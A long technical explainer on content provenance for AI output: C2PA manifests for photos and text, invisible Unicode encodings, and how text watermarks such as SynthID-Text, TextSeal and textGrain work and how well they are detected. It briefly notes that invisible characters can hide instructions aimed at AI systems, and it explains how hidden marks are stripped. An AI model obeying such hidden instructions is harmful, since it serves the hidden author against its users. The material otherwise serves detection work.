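Most pictures have no manifest, because few files ever had one and there are many ways to lose it. IPTC says its Metawatch service checks each month whether news publishers keep the metadata in their photographs. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that the service found manifests in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%. The share had risen to that level by July, from 0.09% in May 2026. It could well be lower elsewhere, since news publishers have more reason than most to prove where their pictures came from.

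A missing record is poor evidence of whether a picture is AI-generated. Suppose a social media feed contains 900 real photographs and 100 AI images. At IPTC's rate, about two of the photographs have a manifest, and suppose 10 of the AI images have kept theirs. That leaves 988 pictures without a manifest, of which 90 are AI images. An unsigned picture from this feed has a 9.1% chance of being an AI image, compared with 10% for a picture chosen at random. The chance is slightly lower because AI images in this feed are more likely than photographs to carry a manifest.

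Signing genuine photographs in the camera could change these numbers. If 90% of the photographs had manifests that survived, 90 photographs and 90 AI images would have none, so an unsigned picture would be equally likely to be either. For nine out of ten unsigned pictures to be AI images, about 99% of the photographs would need a surviving manifest. Meeting Susser and colleagues' condition that nearly everything have a record would also depend on widespread infrastructure for preserving records and on parties who aren't working against each other.

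### How many cameras sign their photographs

Leica released the first consumer camera with C2PA, the M11-P, in October 2023. Young and colleagues list newer devices that support it, including Canon's EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II and Google's Pixel 10 phone. They also list Nikon's Z6 III, but SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality* reports that Nikon revoked its certificates and hadn't restored its C2PA service as of early 2026. It also reports that most cameras that sign photographs don't add a time-stamp, which makes the records less useful in court.

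Phones matter more than cameras here because so many more people carry them. The Pixel 10 brought C2PA to millions of people, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*. This is an advance, but those phones are still a small share of the world's total. Before the Pixel 10, published pictures showed little sign of C2PA. *C2PA Investigations* (2025), written by a supporter of the standard, describes great difficulty in finding a photograph online that ordinary commercial products had made and signed.

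In September 2026, Apple introduced its own system, Reference Image, on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. Apple (2026) criticises C2PA-based systems for attaching the record after capture, when someone may already have tampered with the picture. In Apple's system, the camera sensor signs the raw pixel data before the phone's main software receives it. Apple's time-stamping service provides the earliest and latest times at which the photograph could have been taken. If the photographer later wants to publish the picture, Apple's servers check the data, convert it into a viewable image and sign the result. Every Reference Image has the same Apple signature, so an outsider can't tell whether two of them came from the same phone.

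This design should prevent the trick that fooled the Nikon camera, because a file on a memory card never passes through the sensor. It doesn't rule out photographing an AI picture on a good monitor, since the photograph would still be an accurate record of what the sensor captured. Developers raised this objection, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, notes that Apple runs extra fraud checks on the sensor data but doesn't specify whether they look for photographs of screens.

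Reference Image will do little to make unsigned pictures suspicious, because nearly all iPhone photographs will still circulate without its signature. It works only with the main camera on two new iPhone models, and the photographer has to switch it on before taking the picture. The phone also saves an ordinary version of each photograph, which people can edit and post as usual.

Platforms would also have to change, because viewers can't use a camera's record if the platform removes it during upload. TikTok announced in July 2026 that it was joining C2PA's steering committee (The News International, *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling*, 2026), but the September audit found that it was still removing most of the original marks. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to retain provenance data as far as technically feasible. From 2028, makers of new cameras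 and phones sold there must let users add it. Users will be free to leave it off, and older devices will remain in use for years.

Even if 99% of photographs carried a signed record, the rest wouldn't be a random sample. They would include pictures from people with old phones and from people who turned signing off for their own safety. Young and colleagues expect the public to grow more sceptical of unsigned pictures as records become common, and warn that this could discredit genuine footage of human rights abuses.

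## How to attach a signed record to text, and what copying and pasting does to it

Text can lose its signed record through copying and pasting alone, whereas a picture usually loses its record when a program makes a new version of the file. Suppose a museum asks a chatbot for a history of the lighthouse and publishes it on a signed web page. When a visitor copies the history into an email, the clipboard holds the selected characters, and often formatting such as bold type and links, but not the hidden part of the page that contains the manifest. The same thing happens when someone copies text from a Word document or a PDF.

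To stay with the text, the signed record would have to be stored among the characters, and plain text has no good place for it. A signing tool can add a block to a PNG file for the manifest, which older software can skip. A plain text file has no header, only characters. It also has few spare bits. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million colour values, and a program could store 375 kilobytes in it by changing only the last bit of each value. A 280-character post in English takes about 280 bytes, and a reader would notice a change to almost any of them.

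People also handle text more freely than pictures. They quote a sentence, cut a paragraph or merge two drafts, and often still think of the result as the same text. But each of these changes produces a different hash.

Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots, and *A Conformant Mechanism for Content Binding in Text Streams* (Condrey, 2026) compares several older systems. Mail servers sign emails with DKIM, which puts the signature in the message's header, so pasting the message elsewhere loses it. PGP, which dates from 1991, can put its signature in the body between visible marker lines, and the signature survives if the person copying the message includes those lines.

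### Three ways to attach a manifest

Under version 2.4 of the C2PA specification, a signed record can go in a hidden header in web pages, a visible block in files such as source code, or a run of invisible characters in all other text. Encypher, a company that helped write C2PA's rules for text and sells signing services, publishes free software for all three methods.

Appendix A.7 covers HTML, the format of web pages. The manifest, or a link to it, goes in the page's head, which browsers read but don't display. The publisher can either put the whole manifest in a script element, encoded in Base64 (which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols), or use a link element to give the address of a manifest stored elsewhere. Encypher describes the link as the preferred form. A page can have only one manifest, and a checking program reports an error if it finds more.

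If the manifest is in the page, the hash covers everything except the script element that holds the manifest. A site that inserts a different advertisement or user name for each visitor would therefore probably have to sign each version separately or keep such additions out of the signed article.

Appendix A.9 covers structured text, which includes source code, configuration files and Markdown. These formats generally allow comments, which the computer ignores, or front matter, which holds settings at the top of the file. The signing software adds a block to a comment or the front matter. The block starts with "BEGIN C2PA MANIFEST", ends with "END C2PA MANIFEST", and contains either a web address or the manifest itself in Base64. It follows a "#" in a Python file and two slashes in a JavaScript file. The documentation for the software library *c2pa-structured-text* lists similar forms for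 SQL, CSS, XML and subtitle files. The block normally goes at the start of the file, but it can go at the end if the format reserves the first line.

The hash in this method covers every byte of the file except the block. If a developer runs a tool that tidies the indentation or converts Windows line endings to Unix ones, the check will fail even though the program works as before.

Appendix A.8 describes a method for unstructured text, such as a chat message or a plain text file. According to the documentation for another library, *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the specification reserves this method for cases where no other is feasible. The method relies on Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each text character. Unicode includes 256 invisible characters called variation selectors. A variation selector normally follows another character and determines which form of that character is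 displayed, such as the plain or emoji version of a symbol.

There are 256 variation selectors, one for each possible value of a byte, so software can replace each byte of a manifest with one selector. The software adds an invisible marker character to the end of the text, then a short header that identifies what follows as a C2PA manifest, and then the manifest itself. The reader sees the same text as before.

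To check the text, a program removes this invisible run, normalises the rest and hashes it. Normalising is necessary because Unicode can store a letter such as "é" either as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. Condrey notes that macOS converts text to the second form and some databases convert it to the first, so the bytes can change in transit even if nobody edits the text.

Appendix A.7 of the C2PA standard covered the invisible characters in version 2.3 but covers HTML in version 2.4, so anyone reading about these methods should check which version the writer used.

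### How much an invisible manifest adds

Most text today uses an encoding called UTF-8, in which 16 of the variation selectors take up three bytes each and the other 240 take up four. If every byte value is equally common in the manifest, the average is

(16 × 3 + 240 × 4) / 256 ≈ 3.94 bytes.

A manifest of 10,000 bytes therefore becomes 10,000 invisible characters that take up about 39 kilobytes. If someone attaches it to a 280-character post, less than 3% of the post's characters are visible, and the post takes up about 140 times as much space. A website that counts invisible characters towards a 280-character limit would reject the post.

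The figure of 10,000 bytes is a round number for a manifest without a thumbnail. The real size depends mostly on the certificates and the time-stamp. A tool that reserved 25 kilobytes for the signature, as C2PA suggests for images, would add at least 25,000 characters, or 75 kilobytes, before counting the rest of the manifest.

Base64 is much more compact because each of its characters takes up one byte. It turns the same 10,000 bytes into 13,336 characters, or about 13 kilobytes, but readers can see the characters unless the format hides them. A link takes up far less space than either encoding.

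| Method | Space for a 10,000-byte manifest | Does it travel with copied text? |
|---|---|---|
| HTML, manifest in the page (A.7) | About 13 kB | No |
| HTML, link to a manifest (A.7) | The length of a web address | No |
| Comment block with the manifest (A.9) | About 13 kB | Only if the user copies the block |
| Comment block with a link (A.9) | The length of a web address | Only if the user copies the block |
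| Invisible characters (A.8) | About 39 kB | Only if the user copies the end of the text and the application keeps the characters |

### What happens when someone pastes the text

Suppose the chatbot's provider had signed the lighthouse history with invisible characters. In the best case, the museum's curator copies all four paragraphs, including the invisible run at the end, and pastes them into an empty note. If the note-taking application keeps every character, a checking program can find the run, decode it into bytes and check the signature and certificate as it would for a picture. It then hashes the visible text, finds that the result matches the hash in the manifest and reports a valid Content Credential. The other two methods can't do this for text that someone has copied off the page.

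The history has to stay unchanged, though, with no other text around it. If the curator types "Hi Ana, here's the text" above it, the hash covers the greeting too and no longer matches. An editor that turns straight quotation marks into curly ones would also break the match, because normalising the text doesn't undo such changes.

The application may instead remove the invisible characters. The curator sees no difference, but a checking program finds no manifest and can't distinguish the history from text that never had one. If the application removes only some of the characters, the program may find a damaged manifest and reject it. *c2pa_unstructured_text* offers an optional checksum that catches this damage early, but the checksum isn't part of the C2PA standard.

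Encypher says that the characters persist through copying and pasting, but its documentation doesn't list the applications in which it has tested this. A company that wants to use the method should therefore test it in the programs its text will pass through. It could sign a sample, paste it into its email program or publishing system, send or publish it, copy it back out and run the checker. It would have to repeat the test after updates, since any of these programs could start filtering out invisible characters.

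In the third case, someone quotes one paragraph. If it is the second, the copy leaves out the manifest, which sits at the end of the original text. If it is the last, the copy may include the invisible characters that hold the manifest, and the signature will still pass because the manifest is unchanged. But the hash check will fail, because the manifest contains a single hash of all four paragraphs, which nobody can compute from one of them. The check fails the same way when someone has rewritten the history, so a reader who sees a warning might suspect tampering even though the quotation is accurate.

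Signing each paragraph separately wouldn't solve this. A copy of the whole history would then contain four invisible runs, and Encypher's software treats more than one as an error. Merging two signed texts into one document causes the same error.

### Why the characters may not stay invisible

Carrying data is not an official use of variation selectors. The Unicode Consortium's *Chapter 23*, part of the standard's core text, defines a variation sequence as exactly two characters, a visible one and a selector. Conforming software may use only the sequences on three official lists. A C2PA manifest instead uses thousands of selectors in a row.

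In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) told Unicode's technical committee that this breaks the standard's rules, although they admitted that the relevant section doesn't mention conformance explicitly. They also acknowledged that the run is unlikely to disrupt searching or the way letters join on screen if it comes at the end of the text. They suggested that the EU's duty to mark AI text might have made the need for such a scheme seem urgent. They thought people who work on Unicode might assume the duty concerns formats such as PDF and HTML, while regulators might expect a record even in a plain text file.

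In January 2026, the committee discussed the scheme's fragility, security and conformance, and recommended a formal liaison with C2PA (Unicode Consortium, *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 186*, 2026). In March, some of its members proposed a stricter rule. *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (Freytag, Davis and Scherer, 2026) recommended that software display any misplaced selector as a missing character, which often appears as an empty box. The first selector in a C2PA run follows an invisible marker and each of the others follows another selector, so all of them would count as misplaced, and a signed 280-character post could end with 10,000 boxes.

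Their reason was security, since invisible characters can hide information from users, including instructions that an AI system will read. Condrey argues that C2PA's scheme has the same structure as attacks such as GlassWorm, malware that hid its code in invisible characters. An email filter would therefore have good reason to remove long runs of invisible characters, but it would remove legitimate manifests too.

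In April, the committee adopted formal definitions of variation sequences and new security guidance for Unicode 18.0, based on the revised proposal. The Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 187* (2026) suggest that the guidance on displaying misplaced selectors was weaker than some members wanted. Davis asked for stronger language, and Scherer replied that earlier, stronger drafts had not won agreement because of difficult exceptions. The Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0* announcement confirms that the draft standard revised the conformance rules.

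Anyone can still use C2PA's method, but a provider that adds invisible manifests to every chat reply would rely on thousands of applications to preserve characters that Unicode's experts want to restrict. It seems better to keep the method for closed systems, such as a company's internal messaging, where one organisation controls all the software.

### Visible blocks and stored manifests

Condrey instead proposes a visible block, much like PGP's, that holds the manifest in Base64 between two marker lines below the text. The block uses only ordinary characters that Unicode normalisation doesn't change, so it should survive most copying. The proposal, dated April 2026, is an individual draft for internet engineers and not a standard.

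The block can be much longer than the text it signs. At 76 characters per line, a 10,000-byte manifest would fill 176 lines below a one-sentence message. Software that recognised the format would replace these lines with a small symbol, but most email and chat programs would show them in full, and many people would delete them. A block also doesn't help with quotations, because in the draft a signature covers all the text above the first block. Cutting a paragraph or adding a greeting would still invalidate the signature.

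The provider can also leave the text alone and store the manifest in an online repository. C2PA's guidance describes this as useful for formats that can't hold a manifest, and gives text as an example. A checking program would hash the pasted history and search the repository for that hash. This works even if an application has removed every invisible character. However, C2PA notes that the search fails if the content has changed, so correcting a single comma would stop the program from finding the manifest.

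Searching by fingerprint tolerates small changes, so it could still find the right manifest for a long passage after light editing. Software for fingerprinting text already exists. The search is less useful for a short passage, because many people might independently write "The lighthouse is open from 10 am to 5 pm". C2PA recommends that the checking program compute the fingerprint on the user's own device, so that someone checking a confidential email doesn't have to send its text to the repository. A chatbot provider would also have to create and keep a record for every reply, which raises much the same privacy questions as logging conversations.

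### Simpler hidden characters and look-alike letters

A provider that only wants to label text can hide a much smaller signal than a manifest. One method is to leave an ordinary space for each 0 in a code and substitute a similar-looking Unicode space for each 1. A 200-word passage has 199 spaces, so it can hold 199 bits, which is plenty for an identifier that points to a database entry. A 10,000-byte manifest contains 80,000 bits, so it would need a text of about 80,000 words, the length of a novel.

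If the program repeats a short code in the spaces throughout the text, a quoted paragraph may still contain a complete copy, which is an advantage over a manifest at the end. But anyone can remove the code by replacing the unusual spaces with ordinary ones. No signature ties the code to the words, so anyone can also copy it into a different text.

Look-alike letters work in a similar way. The Cyrillic "а" looks the same as the Latin "a" in most fonts but has a different number in Unicode. A program that removes invisible characters would leave the Cyrillic letter in place. But searching for "lighthouse" won't find the word if one of its letters is Cyrillic, and a spellchecker may flag it. In source code, a changed letter can stop the program from working. Fraudsters use the same trick to imitate web addresses, so the Unicode Consortium maintains a list of characters that people might confuse,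 and was still adding pairs to it in April 2026. Software can use such a list to find the substitutes and change them back.

Unusual characters can also appear by accident. In April 2025, the education company Rumi reported that OpenAI's new o3 and o4-mini models were putting special characters into their longer ChatGPT answers, mainly the narrow no-break space, which looks almost the same as an ordinary space. Rumi suspected a watermark, but OpenAI told the company that the characters weren't one and called them a quirk of large-scale reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good answers.

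A teacher who finds such a character in an essay should be cautious, because the student may have copied a sentence from a website or written in French, where typographers use narrow no-break spaces before some punctuation marks. A student who used ChatGPT could have removed all such characters with one find-and-replace command. A statistical watermark is harder to remove because it consists of the choice of words, which copying preserves.

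### Where signed text works well

Signed records suit text that people receive as a complete file and don't expect to change, such as a PDF. If the museum publishes its lighthouse history as a PDF, people can forward the file as an attachment with the manifest intact. Text copied out of the file has no record, but anyone who doubts the copy can compare it with the signed original.

Published web pages work for the same reason. The encrypted connection already confirms to visitors that they are on the museum's own site. The manifest adds a statement about how the museum made the text, and it can stay with the page if someone saves the HTML file or another site hosts an exact copy. Many browsers alter a page when they save it, so the museum might also offer a signed file to download.

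Source code has little room for a watermark, but a signature works on code of any length. Developers change their files many times a day, so signing every version is impractical, but they can sign the versions they release. If another developer copies a single function into a different project, the copy has no signed record.

Archives are perhaps the easiest case, because their purpose is to keep documents unchanged. A newspaper could store a time-stamped manifest for each old article in a separate repository, without changing the article's file. If someone later circulates an altered version, the newspaper can show which text it held and when.

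## How to put a watermark into generated text

A provider can attach a signed record to finished text, but it has to add a watermark during generation, as the software picks each token. Raschka points out in *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works* that nothing inside the model changes, so a provider can watermark an existing model's text without retraining the model.

### From a secret key to random-looking numbers

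Take "The weather today was cold and" again, and suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4. The software combines the last few tokens (the window) with the secret key. According to Raschka, Claude's window is four words long. A pseudorandom function, or PRF, then computes a number between 0 and 1 for each candidate token v:

r(v) = PRF(key, window, v).

The same inputs always give the same number, so anyone with the key can later recompute the numbers from the passage, without the prompt or the model.

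The window has to be short because a detector may receive only a paragraph from the middle of an answer. With a four-word window, changing one word spoils the numbers for that word and the next four. A shorter window would limit this damage, but shorter windows recur more often, and each recurrence produces the same numbers.

The main watermarking methods all start with this step. They differ in how they use the numbers to choose a word.

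### The green list

The University of Maryland's green-list method uses the numbers to split the vocabulary in two. For each window, some of the tokens (say half) go on a green list and the rest on a red list. The model's output starts as raw scores, which the software converts into probabilities. Before converting them, it adds a fixed amount δ to the score of every green token. A green token with probability p then has the new probability

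p′ = p × e^δ / (G × e^δ + 1 − G),

where G is the original probability of all the green tokens together. A red token's new probability is p divided by the same denominator.

Suppose δ is 2, so e^δ is about 7.39. If "grey" is green and "overcast" is red, the probability of "grey" rises from 0.40 to 0.83. If the colours are the other way round, it falls to 0.08. If both words are green or both are red, it stays at 0.40. These four cases are about equally likely, and their average is 0.43. The green list therefore makes "grey" slightly more common than it would be without the watermark, even when averaged over all possible keys.

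The relative error is larger when one token is nearly certain. If the right token has a probability of 99% and a wrong one has 1%, the same calculation shows that the watermark raises the wrong one to 2.3% on average. In a computer program, that could more than double the chance of a misplaced bracket. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) cites a study in which a watermark of this type, applied at every token, lowered the share of programs that passed their tests. Restricting the watermark to high-entropy steps, where the next token is less certain, largely solved the problem.

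### Gumbel-max

Aaronson's method from 2022, now usually called Gumbel-max, leaves the model's probabilities alone and replaces only the random draw. For each token, the software computes

r^(1/p)

and picks the token with the largest result. Suppose the key gives "overcast" the number 0.5 and "grey" 0.7. The results are 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.315 for "overcast" and 0.7^(1/0.4) = 0.410 for "grey", so the software writes "grey", although the model considered it less likely.

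Over many keys, "grey" still wins exactly 40% of the time. If r₁ is the number for "overcast" and r₂ the number for "grey", then "grey" wins when r₂ is greater than r₁^(0.4/0.6), or r₁^(2/3). Since r₂ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of this is 1 − r₁^(2/3). The average of r₁^(2/3) over all values of r₁ is 0.6, so "grey" wins with probability 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Meta's watermark, gives the proof for any number of tokens.

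The chosen token tends to have a high number, and a detector looks for this pattern. But once the provider has fixed the key, there is no randomness left, so a user who sends the same prompt twice gets exactly the same answer. The method can also get stuck repeating a phrase within an answer, because each repetition brings back the same numbers, which may lead to the same phrase again.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

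Google DeepMind's method, described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), keeps some ordinary randomness and chooses each token through a tournament. The software draws candidate tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, so a likely token can enter more than once. For each round, the key and the window give each token a new value, which is 0 or 1 in the simplest version. The software compares the candidates in pairs and keeps the one with the higher value, choosing at random if the values are equal. The winner of the last round becomes the next token in the text.

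With one round and two draws, the chance of drawing "grey" twice is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the chance of drawing one "grey" and one "overcast" is 0.48. If the key gives "grey" a 1 and "overcast" a 0, "grey" wins whenever it is drawn, so its probability is 0.16 + 0.48 = 0.64. If the values are reversed, "grey" wins only when it is drawn twice, so its probability is 0.16. If the values are equal, "grey" also wins half of the mixed draws, so its probability is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40. The table compares these results with the green list.

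| Which word the key favours | Probability of "grey" with the green list (δ = 2) | Probability of "grey" with one tournament round |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (both values low) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Neither (both values high) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "Grey" | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| "Overcast" | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.40 |

The tournament's average is exactly the model's own probability. For a vocabulary of any size, a round changes a token's probability from p to

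p × (1 + g − F),

where g is the token's value and F is the total probability of all tokens with the value 1. The next round applies the same formula to the result, with new values. If the key favours "grey" in two rounds running, its probability rises from 0.40 to 0.64 and then to 0.87.

More rounds make the watermark stronger, but they also make the choice of words less random. Running a thirty-round tournament would require drawing 2³⁰ candidates, more than a billion, for each word, so the software can use the formula instead.

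SynthID-Text also has a setting that strengthens the signal but no longer preserves the average exactly. One way to do this is to have three draws in each match. The four probabilities for "grey" are then 0.40, 0.40, 0.78 and 0.06, which average 0.41. Nemecek and colleagues call this setting the distortionary configuration. They write that vendors report using the other configuration, but nobody outside Anthropic can check which settings Claude uses.

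### What "distortion-free" leaves out

Gumbel-max and the two-draw tournament are distortion-free, which means each token keeps the model's probability when averaged over all possible keys. A provider may use the same key for months, but this doesn't make the writing odd because the numbers change with every window. The key favours "grey" in one place and an unrelated word in the next, so it doesn't consistently favour any type of word, such as gloomy or long ones.

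There are also many good ways to write most passages. Raschka's version of the weather example has seven places where either of two words would do, which gives 128 acceptable texts. Aaronson writes in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* that a model already samples each whole answer from an enormous number of texts of about equal quality, so a watermark can influence the choice without an ordinary user noticing.

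However, the guarantee covers only one answer at a time. Suppose two people send the weather prompt to the same model. Without a watermark, the chance that both get the same word is 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. With a shared key, it rises to 58% on average for one tournament round and to 100% for Gumbel-max. A shop that asks for 50 descriptions of the same mug may therefore get descriptions that are more alike than they would be without a watermark.

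Repetition within a single answer can also break the guarantee. When a window recurs, its numbers recur too, so the choices are no longer independent and the answer as a whole no longer follows the model's probabilities. The usual remedy is to watermark only the first occurrence of each window and make an ordinary random choice after that. Sander, Chang and colleagues left this remedy out of their main tests because they considered repeated windows of three or more tokens rare. The follow-up paper, *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), found that they were common in long passages of model reasoning. In passages of up to 2,048 tokens, 16% of positions repeated an earlier window when the model was answering general questions, and 34% when it was solving programming problems. A provider whose model writes code or reasons at length should therefore watermark only the first occurrence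 of each window.

### How the 2026 systems restore variety

A distortion-free watermark can't fully avoid this loss of variety. The TextSeal2 paper proves that no such watermark can give a detector more evidence per token than the entropy the key removes. Designers can only choose how much variety to give up and try to get as much evidence as possible for that loss.

OpenAI's textGrain makes that decision explicit by setting a budget, which is the share of each token's entropy that the key may remove. With a budget of 50%, an even choice between two words would keep half a bit of entropy. That is about as much as in an 89-to-11 choice, with the key deciding which word is the favourite. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, set out the method, which works roughly like this:

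1. The key and the window sort the vocabulary into blocks. They also fill a table with random-looking scores, with one row for each block and a fixed number of columns.
2. The software spreads the probability of each block across the columns, putting as much as it can where the scores are high. Each block must keep its total probability, each column must receive an equal share, and the key must stay within its budget.
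3. The key selects a column. The software draws a block at random according to the probabilities in that column, and then draws a token from the block in the model's original proportions.

With m columns, a token with probability p(w) in block b has the probability

m × π(b, j) × p(w) / p(b)

once the key has selected column j. Here π(b, j) is the amount that step 2 put in that cell, and p(b) is the total for the block. Averaged over the columns, this comes back to p(w), so textGrain is distortion-free. The fresh random draws in step 3 are what let a repeated prompt produce different answers.

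The second step takes time because it can't start until the model has computed its probabilities. It added 1 to 3 milliseconds per token in Meta's reimplementation, or 0.2 to 0.4 in a minimal version. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also prove that, with a fixed number of columns, textGrain's watermark is harder to detect than Gumbel-max's in heavily edited text. They trace this to the columns rather than the amount of entropy removed, because they constructed another method that removes the same amount and stays detectable where textGrain doesn't.

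Meta's TextSeal uses Gumbel-max with two keys and picks one at random for each token. If the two keys are equally likely, two people who send the weather prompt use the same key half the time and then get the same word. Otherwise they have the ordinary 52% chance of a match, so the overall chance is 76%. But a detector has no way to identify which key produced which token. Averaging the scores from both keys halves the signal but reduces the random variation only by a factor of √2, so a passage would have to be about twice as long to compensate.

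TextSeal2 avoids that loss by merging the keys into one set of numbers and mixing in fresh random noise. For each token, it replaces r with

r′ = Φ(ρ × Φ⁻¹(r) + √(1 − ρ²) × η),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a number between 0 and 1 into a value on a bell curve, Φ converts it back, and η is the noise, drawn from the same bell curve. The setting ρ controls the strength. At 0 there is no watermark, and at 1 the result is plain Gumbel-max. At 0.81, the key removes about half of the entropy.

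In the Gumbel-max example, "grey" won with 0.7 against 0.5. Suppose ρ is 0.81 and the noise is −1 for "grey" and +1 for "overcast". The numbers become 0.44 and 0.72, the final results are 0.13 and 0.58, and "overcast" wins. With other noise, "grey" would win again, so the key still influences the choice but no longer determines it.

Mistral announced a different approach on 2 December. Its *Keyrings and TextOrca* describes a set of keyrings, each holding several keys. The software secretly picks one keyring for each request and uses it for every token in the answer, and the next request will probably use another. Mistral tested between 1 and 64 keyrings. Even with 64, if ten people send the same prompt, there is a 52% chance that at least two share a keyring and get very similar or identical answers. Mistral can reduce this by adding noise in the same way as TextSeal2, though this slightly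 weakens detection.

A provider could also give each customer a different key, then identify the customer by finding out which key matched a text. Anthropic says that its watermark carries no identifying information and can't lead back to a person, organisation or chat. Nemecek and colleagues note that the published SynthID-Text method stores nothing about the user, but that no outside test could show how a company assigns its keys.

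### When a smaller model drafts the text

Many providers speed up their models with speculative decoding. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them together. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, replaces that one and discards the rest. The replacement must be drawn from adjusted probabilities, and directly reusing the same keyed numbers to draw it would distort the text. Some systems use a second key for these replacement tokens, which weakens the watermark.

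To measure how much this matters, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues had the model Qwen3.5-9B answer general questions, with each watermark set so that repeated answers were equally varied. They then counted how many 200-token answers a detector recognised as watermarked at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| System | Recognised without a draft model | Recognised with a draft model |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
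| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

The final token of each round of drafting made up 37% of the text, so a weak signal there noticeably weakened the watermark. TextSeal2 avoids this by choosing the final token with what remains of the keyed numbers after drafting. OpenAI's own procedure for textGrain raised its figure to 84%, but the large model then kept fewer drafts and produced 5% fewer tokens per round.

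The differences between the top three systems in the first column are within the margin of error. That fits OpenAI's assessment that textGrain "matched or exceeded" approaches such as SynthID, which Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) quotes from The Verge. But Meta was testing its own system against a rival's, and had to rebuild textGrain because OpenAI hasn't published the code. Mistral reports that Keyrings detects more than SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2. The ranking is uncertain until someone without a competing product compares the systems.

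### Why code, short facts and proofreading carry little signal

All these methods depend on the model having a real choice. With Gumbel-max, the keyed number of a chosen token with probability p averages 1/(1 + p). For an even choice between two words, that is 0.67, compared with 0.50 in unmarked text. If the probabilities are 99% and 1%, the average over both outcomes is only 0.507. Random variation in the average shrinks slowly as a text gets longer, so a text made up entirely of such lopsided choices would have to be about 500 times as long as one made up of even choices to stand out as clearly in a simple average. Better tests do less badly, but no test can detect a watermark where the model had no choice.

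When one token is much more likely than the other, the key rarely changes the choice. If the likely token's number is 0.5, the unlikely one needs a number above 0.993 to be chosen. This protects the text from mistakes, but it also leaves almost no watermark for the detector to find.

Short factual answers leave little room for a watermark. Asked for the capital of Germany, a good model gives "Berlin" a probability so close to 1 that it will write that word with any key. Even in an ordinary paragraph, Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) counts only 8 likely places out of 55 words where a similar word could have worked. Anthropic warns that the mark may fail on short or factual passages, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations*.

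When Claude proofreads an essay, it is mostly copying. After "The keeper lit the", the next token is almost certainly whatever the writer wrote next, so each copied word has near-zero entropy. The only other tokens are the corrections, and most of those probably have one right answer.

In code, the rules of the language fix most of the brackets, keywords and punctuation, and a variable must keep the same name from line to line. The programmer mainly chooses new names, comments and the overall structure. If the museum asks for a script that prints the lighthouse's opening hours, the model can choose between "opening_time" and "open_hour" once, then must repeat its choice.

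Two sets of tests differ on how hard it is to detect watermarks in code. Nemecek and colleagues measured how well a detector could separate marked from unmarked text on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.78 and 0.82 on prose from two models, but only 0.55 and 0.57 on code. In the TextSeal2 tests, detectors recognised 39% to 59% of programming answers at 256 tokens, depending on the watermark. Length probably explains much of the difference between the tests, because fewer than one in a hundred code samples from one of Nemecek and colleagues' models reached 200 tokens. Nemecek and colleagues also used a simpler detector. A watermark in a long program may therefore be detectable, but a short function will usually look unmarked.

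A provider could leave low-entropy tokens unwatermarked. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no company discloses whether it does this, or for how much of its output. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a piece of Claude's code has a weak watermark or none.

### Does the watermark make the text worse?

When Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, many users thought it would make Claude's output worse. In *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, Gruber (2026) argued that a tool shouldn't give up "an iota" of clarity or quality to hide clues about where a text came from. The most common complaint online was that a watermark would inevitably damage code.

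Gruber is right that the watermark changes which words appear. But without it, a random number would have chosen between "overcast" and "grey", and that choice would be no better for the writing than one made with the key. The objection is stronger against the green list, which does shift the probabilities. In theory, a distortion-free method should cause no loss of quality, on average, in a single answer, and experiments can check whether real software achieves this.

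In the largest test, Dathathri and colleagues compared nearly 20 million live responses from Google's Gemini chatbot, some watermarked and some not, and found no difference in users' feedback. The size of the test makes a noticeable drop in quality unlikely. Still, Google ran the test itself and published only overall results, so a problem confined to one language or type of task could have gone unnoticed. Because users rated single answers, the test also didn't measure whether repeated answers became more alike.

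In Meta's human evaluation of TextSeal, people made 6,000 side-by-side comparisons across five languages and perceived no difference in quality. The models' accuracy on 12 benchmarks also stayed about the same. A study published in May by the European Commission (2026) concluded that marking methods don't significantly lower text quality.

Nemecek and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University ran a smaller test whose method outsiders can inspect. They used the public version of SynthID-Text, in its distortion-free setting, with two open models from 2024, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. For prose, each model answered 500 open-ended questions three times. The first two answers used the same random seed, one with the watermark and one without. The third had no watermark and used a different seed, to show how much two unwatermarked answers differ. For code, they repeated this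 with 364 programming problems and took ten samples per problem.

| Measure | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity with the watermark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Change in perplexity with a new seed only | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| How often a judge preferred the marked prose | 50.1% | 51.5% |
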